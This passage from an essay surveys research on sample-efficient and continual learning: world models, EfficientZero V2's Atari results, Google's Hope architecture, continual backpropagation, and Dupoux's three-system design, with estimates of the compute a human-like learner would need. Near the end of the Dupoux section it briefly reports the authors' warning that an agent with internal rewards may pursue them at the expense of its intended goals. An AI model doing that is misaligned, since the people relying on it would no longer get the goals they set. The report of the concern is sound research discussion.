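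Learned world models alone do not seem to be enough for the driving test. Waymo and Tesla already train their driving software in such models, although the small computers in their cars limit the size of the finished network. For many programming tasks, a learned world model would not be useful, because running the program takes less compute and is more accurate than predicting its result. Learned world models should help most where real attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous.

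### Two hours of Atari

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines a learned world model with explicit planning. The agent turns each screen into a compact set of numbers and learns to predict how those numbers and the score will change after an action. Before each move, it searches through several imagined sequences of actions. It then trains itself to choose the moves that looked best in the search.

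The agent also reuses old experience, which can be misleading. Early in training, a good position may have led to a poor score only because the agent played badly afterwards. EfficientZero V2 therefore goes back to the old position and uses its current model and policy to imagine better continuations. Its new estimate of the position's value is the average, over N imagined sequences, of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴ · v(H)

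where r₀, r₁ and so on are the predicted rewards, H is the number of steps imagined and v(H) is the estimated value of the position at the end. Wang and colleagues prove that the error in the new estimate is at most an amount that shrinks as the model's predictions improve. At the beginning, when the model is still poor, the agent relies more on the rewards it actually received.

They gave the agent about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. The usual score is

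(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

so random play gets 0 and the human reference gets 1. EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. However, it beat the human score on only 15 of the 26 games. Breakout and Demon Attack, where it scored more than 12 times the human level, account for over 40 per cent of the total. Without these two, the mean of the other 24 would be about 1.5.

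The method did worst when it had to do many things right before getting any reward. In Private Eye, a detective game, it scored 100 points, while the human reference was 69,571. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road before it scores, it scored zero. The search can't find a route to a reward that the model has never learned to predict. People have some idea of what a detective or a chicken beside a road is supposed to do, so they don't have to find the goal by accident.

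A built-in drive to explore can make up for some of this missing knowledge. Agent57, an earlier DeepMind system, received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and beat the human reference score on all 57 games in a larger Atari set. This drive helped it find the games' rewards, but it still didn't learn at human speed, since it needed vastly more than two hours of play.

Byrnes also doubts that these figures are comparable with human practice. AlphaZero trained on about 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest, he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learned. As with repeated training on the same text, he objects that people have no spare time for so much extra practice. A commenter suggested that unconscious simulation in the brain might run much faster than real life,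 but Byrnes found this implausible. Rats do replay their movements faster than they made them, but replaying past movements is very different from practising millions of new games.

### Weights that keep changing

Dreamer 4 and EfficientZero V2 learn efficiently from experience, but neither was tested on learning one skill after another for years. Other researchers have tried to design networks that can keep learning this way.

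*Nested Learning* (2025), a paper from Google, describes a neural network as a set of nested learning processes, each with its own information and rate of change. Its architecture, Hope, extends the usual division between short-term and long-term memory to a range of speeds. Suppose one part of a network changes every 10 tokens, another every 1,000 and a third every 100,000. The first part can adapt to the current conversation. For someone who processes 30,000 tokens a day, the third changes only about every three days, so one misleading conversation would have little effect on it. The paper reports that Hope improves continual learning and reasoning over long contexts while remaining competitive as a general language model. Slow parts can protect old knowledge, but the system still needs a way to select what they learn.

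*Nested Learning* treats catastrophic forgetting as a consequence of limited capacity, since a network that compresses its experience into a fixed number of weights must discard something. This may be compatible with Sutton's view that forgetting is curable, because the two views, though they seem to conflict, may concern different limits. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each has 140 GB of storage. A person's 200 million tokens of language would fit into 0.4 GB, so lack of space can't explain why such a model would forget one year's words when it learned the next year's. But the model also has to store what it learned from trillions of tokens of pretraining, and even a child has to discard most of the detail in what she sees. A good learning rule could prevent much unnecessary forgetting, though any finite network would still have to forget some of what it learned.

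Continual backpropagation, which Dohare, Sutton and colleagues described in 2024, mainly deals with the loss of plasticity, a network's ability to learn new things. One cause of this loss is that some units, the small calculators inside each layer, end up giving the same output for almost every input, which leaves little for training to adjust. The algorithm estimates how useful each unit is by keeping a running average of

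|output of the unit| × sum of |weights leading out of it|

The algorithm occasionally replaces some of the least useful units with new ones that have random incoming weights. The outgoing weights start at zero, so a new unit does not affect the network's behaviour until training changes them. The algorithm also protects new units from replacement for a while so that they have time to become useful.

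This should help a network learn its thousandth task as easily as its first. It doesn't by itself make learning from one example possible, and it might cause some forgetting. For example, a unit that matters only on icy roads could look useless after a long summer, so the algorithm might replace it before winter.

Sutton and Javed want to go much further at their company, Oak Lab. According to Sequoia Capital, they are aiming for a trillion-parameter mind that stays coherent as it learns and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Sutton thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake", because they think the world is too complex for any agent to capture and a simulator has the same limit. This objection need not apply to all imagined practice. In 1991 Sutton proposed Dyna, an agent that learns,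 acts and plans with its own model of the world, which can improve with each new experience, unlike a developer's fixed simulator. The 20-watt mind is still a research goal, so nobody can yet say whether it would pass the driving test.

### Observation, action and a controller

Dupoux and colleagues think researchers have worked on the parts of human learning separately and now need to combine them. They propose a design with three systems. System A learns from observation, as a language model does when it predicts text. System B learns from action, as an agent does when it plays Atari games. System M, for meta-control, decides when to use each of the other two, what data to send it and when to replay old experience.

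In the learner driver, System A would have spent years predicting traffic while she rode as a passenger. In her first lesson, System B would test the pedals, and the results would improve System A's predictions. If those predictions were poor at roundabouts, System M would detect the errors and direct more attention and practice there. At night, System M could disconnect the senses and muscles and let the other two systems learn from memory.

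Watching an expert isn't enough to learn to drive, because the learner sees how the car moves but not how hard the driver presses the brake. She has to translate what she sees into movements of her own body. Robot builders often avoid this problem by having people operate the robot and recording the commands. This gives good examples, but it limits how many skills a robot can learn. According to Dupoux and colleagues, a system that properly combined learning from observation (System A) with learning from action (System B) could learn from ordinary video of people.

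They suggest that simulated evolution should produce System M, which would then stay fixed during the agent's life. An outer search would choose starting settings, φ, that lead agents to do well over a whole lifetime. In the inner loop, each agent would use its experience to update A and B under the control of M. The search could require an enormous amount of computation, because each complete life gives the outer search only one result. If a computer could simulate 18 years a thousand times faster than real time, one life would take 6.6 days. A million lives would take 10,000 such computers 1.8 years.

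Dupoux and colleagues describe a design but report no experiments, and they say that fully autonomous learning of this breadth is "probably decades away". They propose testing the parts separately and comparing systems with people, for example on how many attempts they need to learn a new video game or how many hours of a language they must hear to learn it. They also warn that an agent with its own internal rewards may pursue them at the expense of its intended goals, much as people can become addicted.

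Their claim that AI models learn essentially nothing once deployed is too strong if learning in context counts, since Astra discovered the rules of new games while its weights stayed fixed. They acknowledge methods that let models adapt during use, but regard them as minor variations on a rigid system. Their comparison is with a child, who learns a whole language after birth.

| Requirement | Dreamer 4 | EfficientZero V2 | Hope | Continual backpropagation | Systems A, B and M |
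|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting updates from few examples | No learning after training | Fast on many games | Fast and slow parts | Keeps learning possible, not necessarily fast | Planned |
| No loss of old skills | No test | No test across games | Some reported improvement | Not its main purpose | Planned, with replay |
| Rare and delayed feedback | Practises in imagination | Weak when rewards are rare | Not its purpose | Not its purpose | Planned, with internal rewards |
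| Choosing what to try next | People choose the data and tasks | Explores, but fails on some games | Not its purpose | Not its purpose | Main job of System M |
| Planning over long stretches | People supply the intermediate tasks | Searches a short way ahead | Not its purpose | Not its purpose | Planned |
| Starting assumptions or drives | Learns them from Minecraft video | Starts each game without them | From language training | None added | Simulated evolution |

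The filled cells in different columns come from very different systems, and nobody has shown that one system could combine their strengths. Replay might protect old skills, for example, but it would take computing time away from imagined practice. The world model would also change while the agent was learning to use it.

### One graphics card or thousands

Byrnes and the online essay both describe model-based reinforcement learning as an important missing part of today's language models. They disagree about how much computing power a human-like learner would need. Byrnes guesses that "something like one consumer gaming GPU" would be enough to train it from scratch and to run it. The essay predicts that training would take at least a thousand times as much.

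If a gaming card does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it would do about 5.7 × 10²² in 18 years. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so Llama 3 70B, with 15 trillion tokens, needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴, or 110 times as many. A thousand cards running for 18 years would do about nine times as many operations as Llama's training took. A large AI company could afford either amount, but the difference matters more for everyone else. If Byrnes is right, anyone with a gaming computer and the right algorithm could train such a system, and governments could not prevent this by controlling large data centers. The essay says such controls would still work.

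The case for the higher figure is that most known ways of learning from less data use more computation. Training on the same text four times works almost as well as training on four times as much text, but takes just as much computation. In 2025, Zitong Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to existing ones, then added these documents to its training text. This gave up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given, but training the model to write the documents and then generating them took extra computation. EfficientZero V2 searches through simulated moves for each real move. Dreamer 4 has only 2 billion weights, yet Hafner and colleagues trained their models on between 256 and 1,024 of Google's specialised chips.

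Better algorithms can be an exception because they can save both data and computation. The essay's author cites pretraining on cellular automata as an example, though results from Stern and colleagues cast doubt on it. The author expects such easy gains to run out and doubts that the brain has a much better rule for adjusting its connections. So far, training methods that more closely resemble biology have not outperformed standard training on graphics cards.

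Byrnes replies that he bases his estimate mainly on how much useful computation he thinks the brain does, not on data efficiency, so the size of the brain is an important point of disagreement. If each of its roughly 150 trillion synapses corresponded to one 4-bit weight, the weights would fill 75 terabytes, or the memory of over 2,300 cards with 32 GB each. Byrnes does not accept that every biological detail matters in this way. He points out that a realistic physical model of a transistor may have 22 parameters, but a computer uses the transistor only as a switch. He also sees little resemblance between the brain's circuits and the layers of a transformer. If an undiscovered algorithm works quite differently, the resources that existing methods use are a poor guide to what it would need.

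A commenter noted that training an adult-level system on one gaming card might take years or decades. By the calculation above, finishing the equivalent of 18 years in three months would take 72 cards, even if the work divided perfectly between them. The essay is less certain about the hardware needed to run a system after training, but suggests that a finished AGI might fit on one consumer card. Such a system probably could not keep learning much on that card, because updating its world model, replaying old experience and practising in imagination would take far more computation than answering a question.
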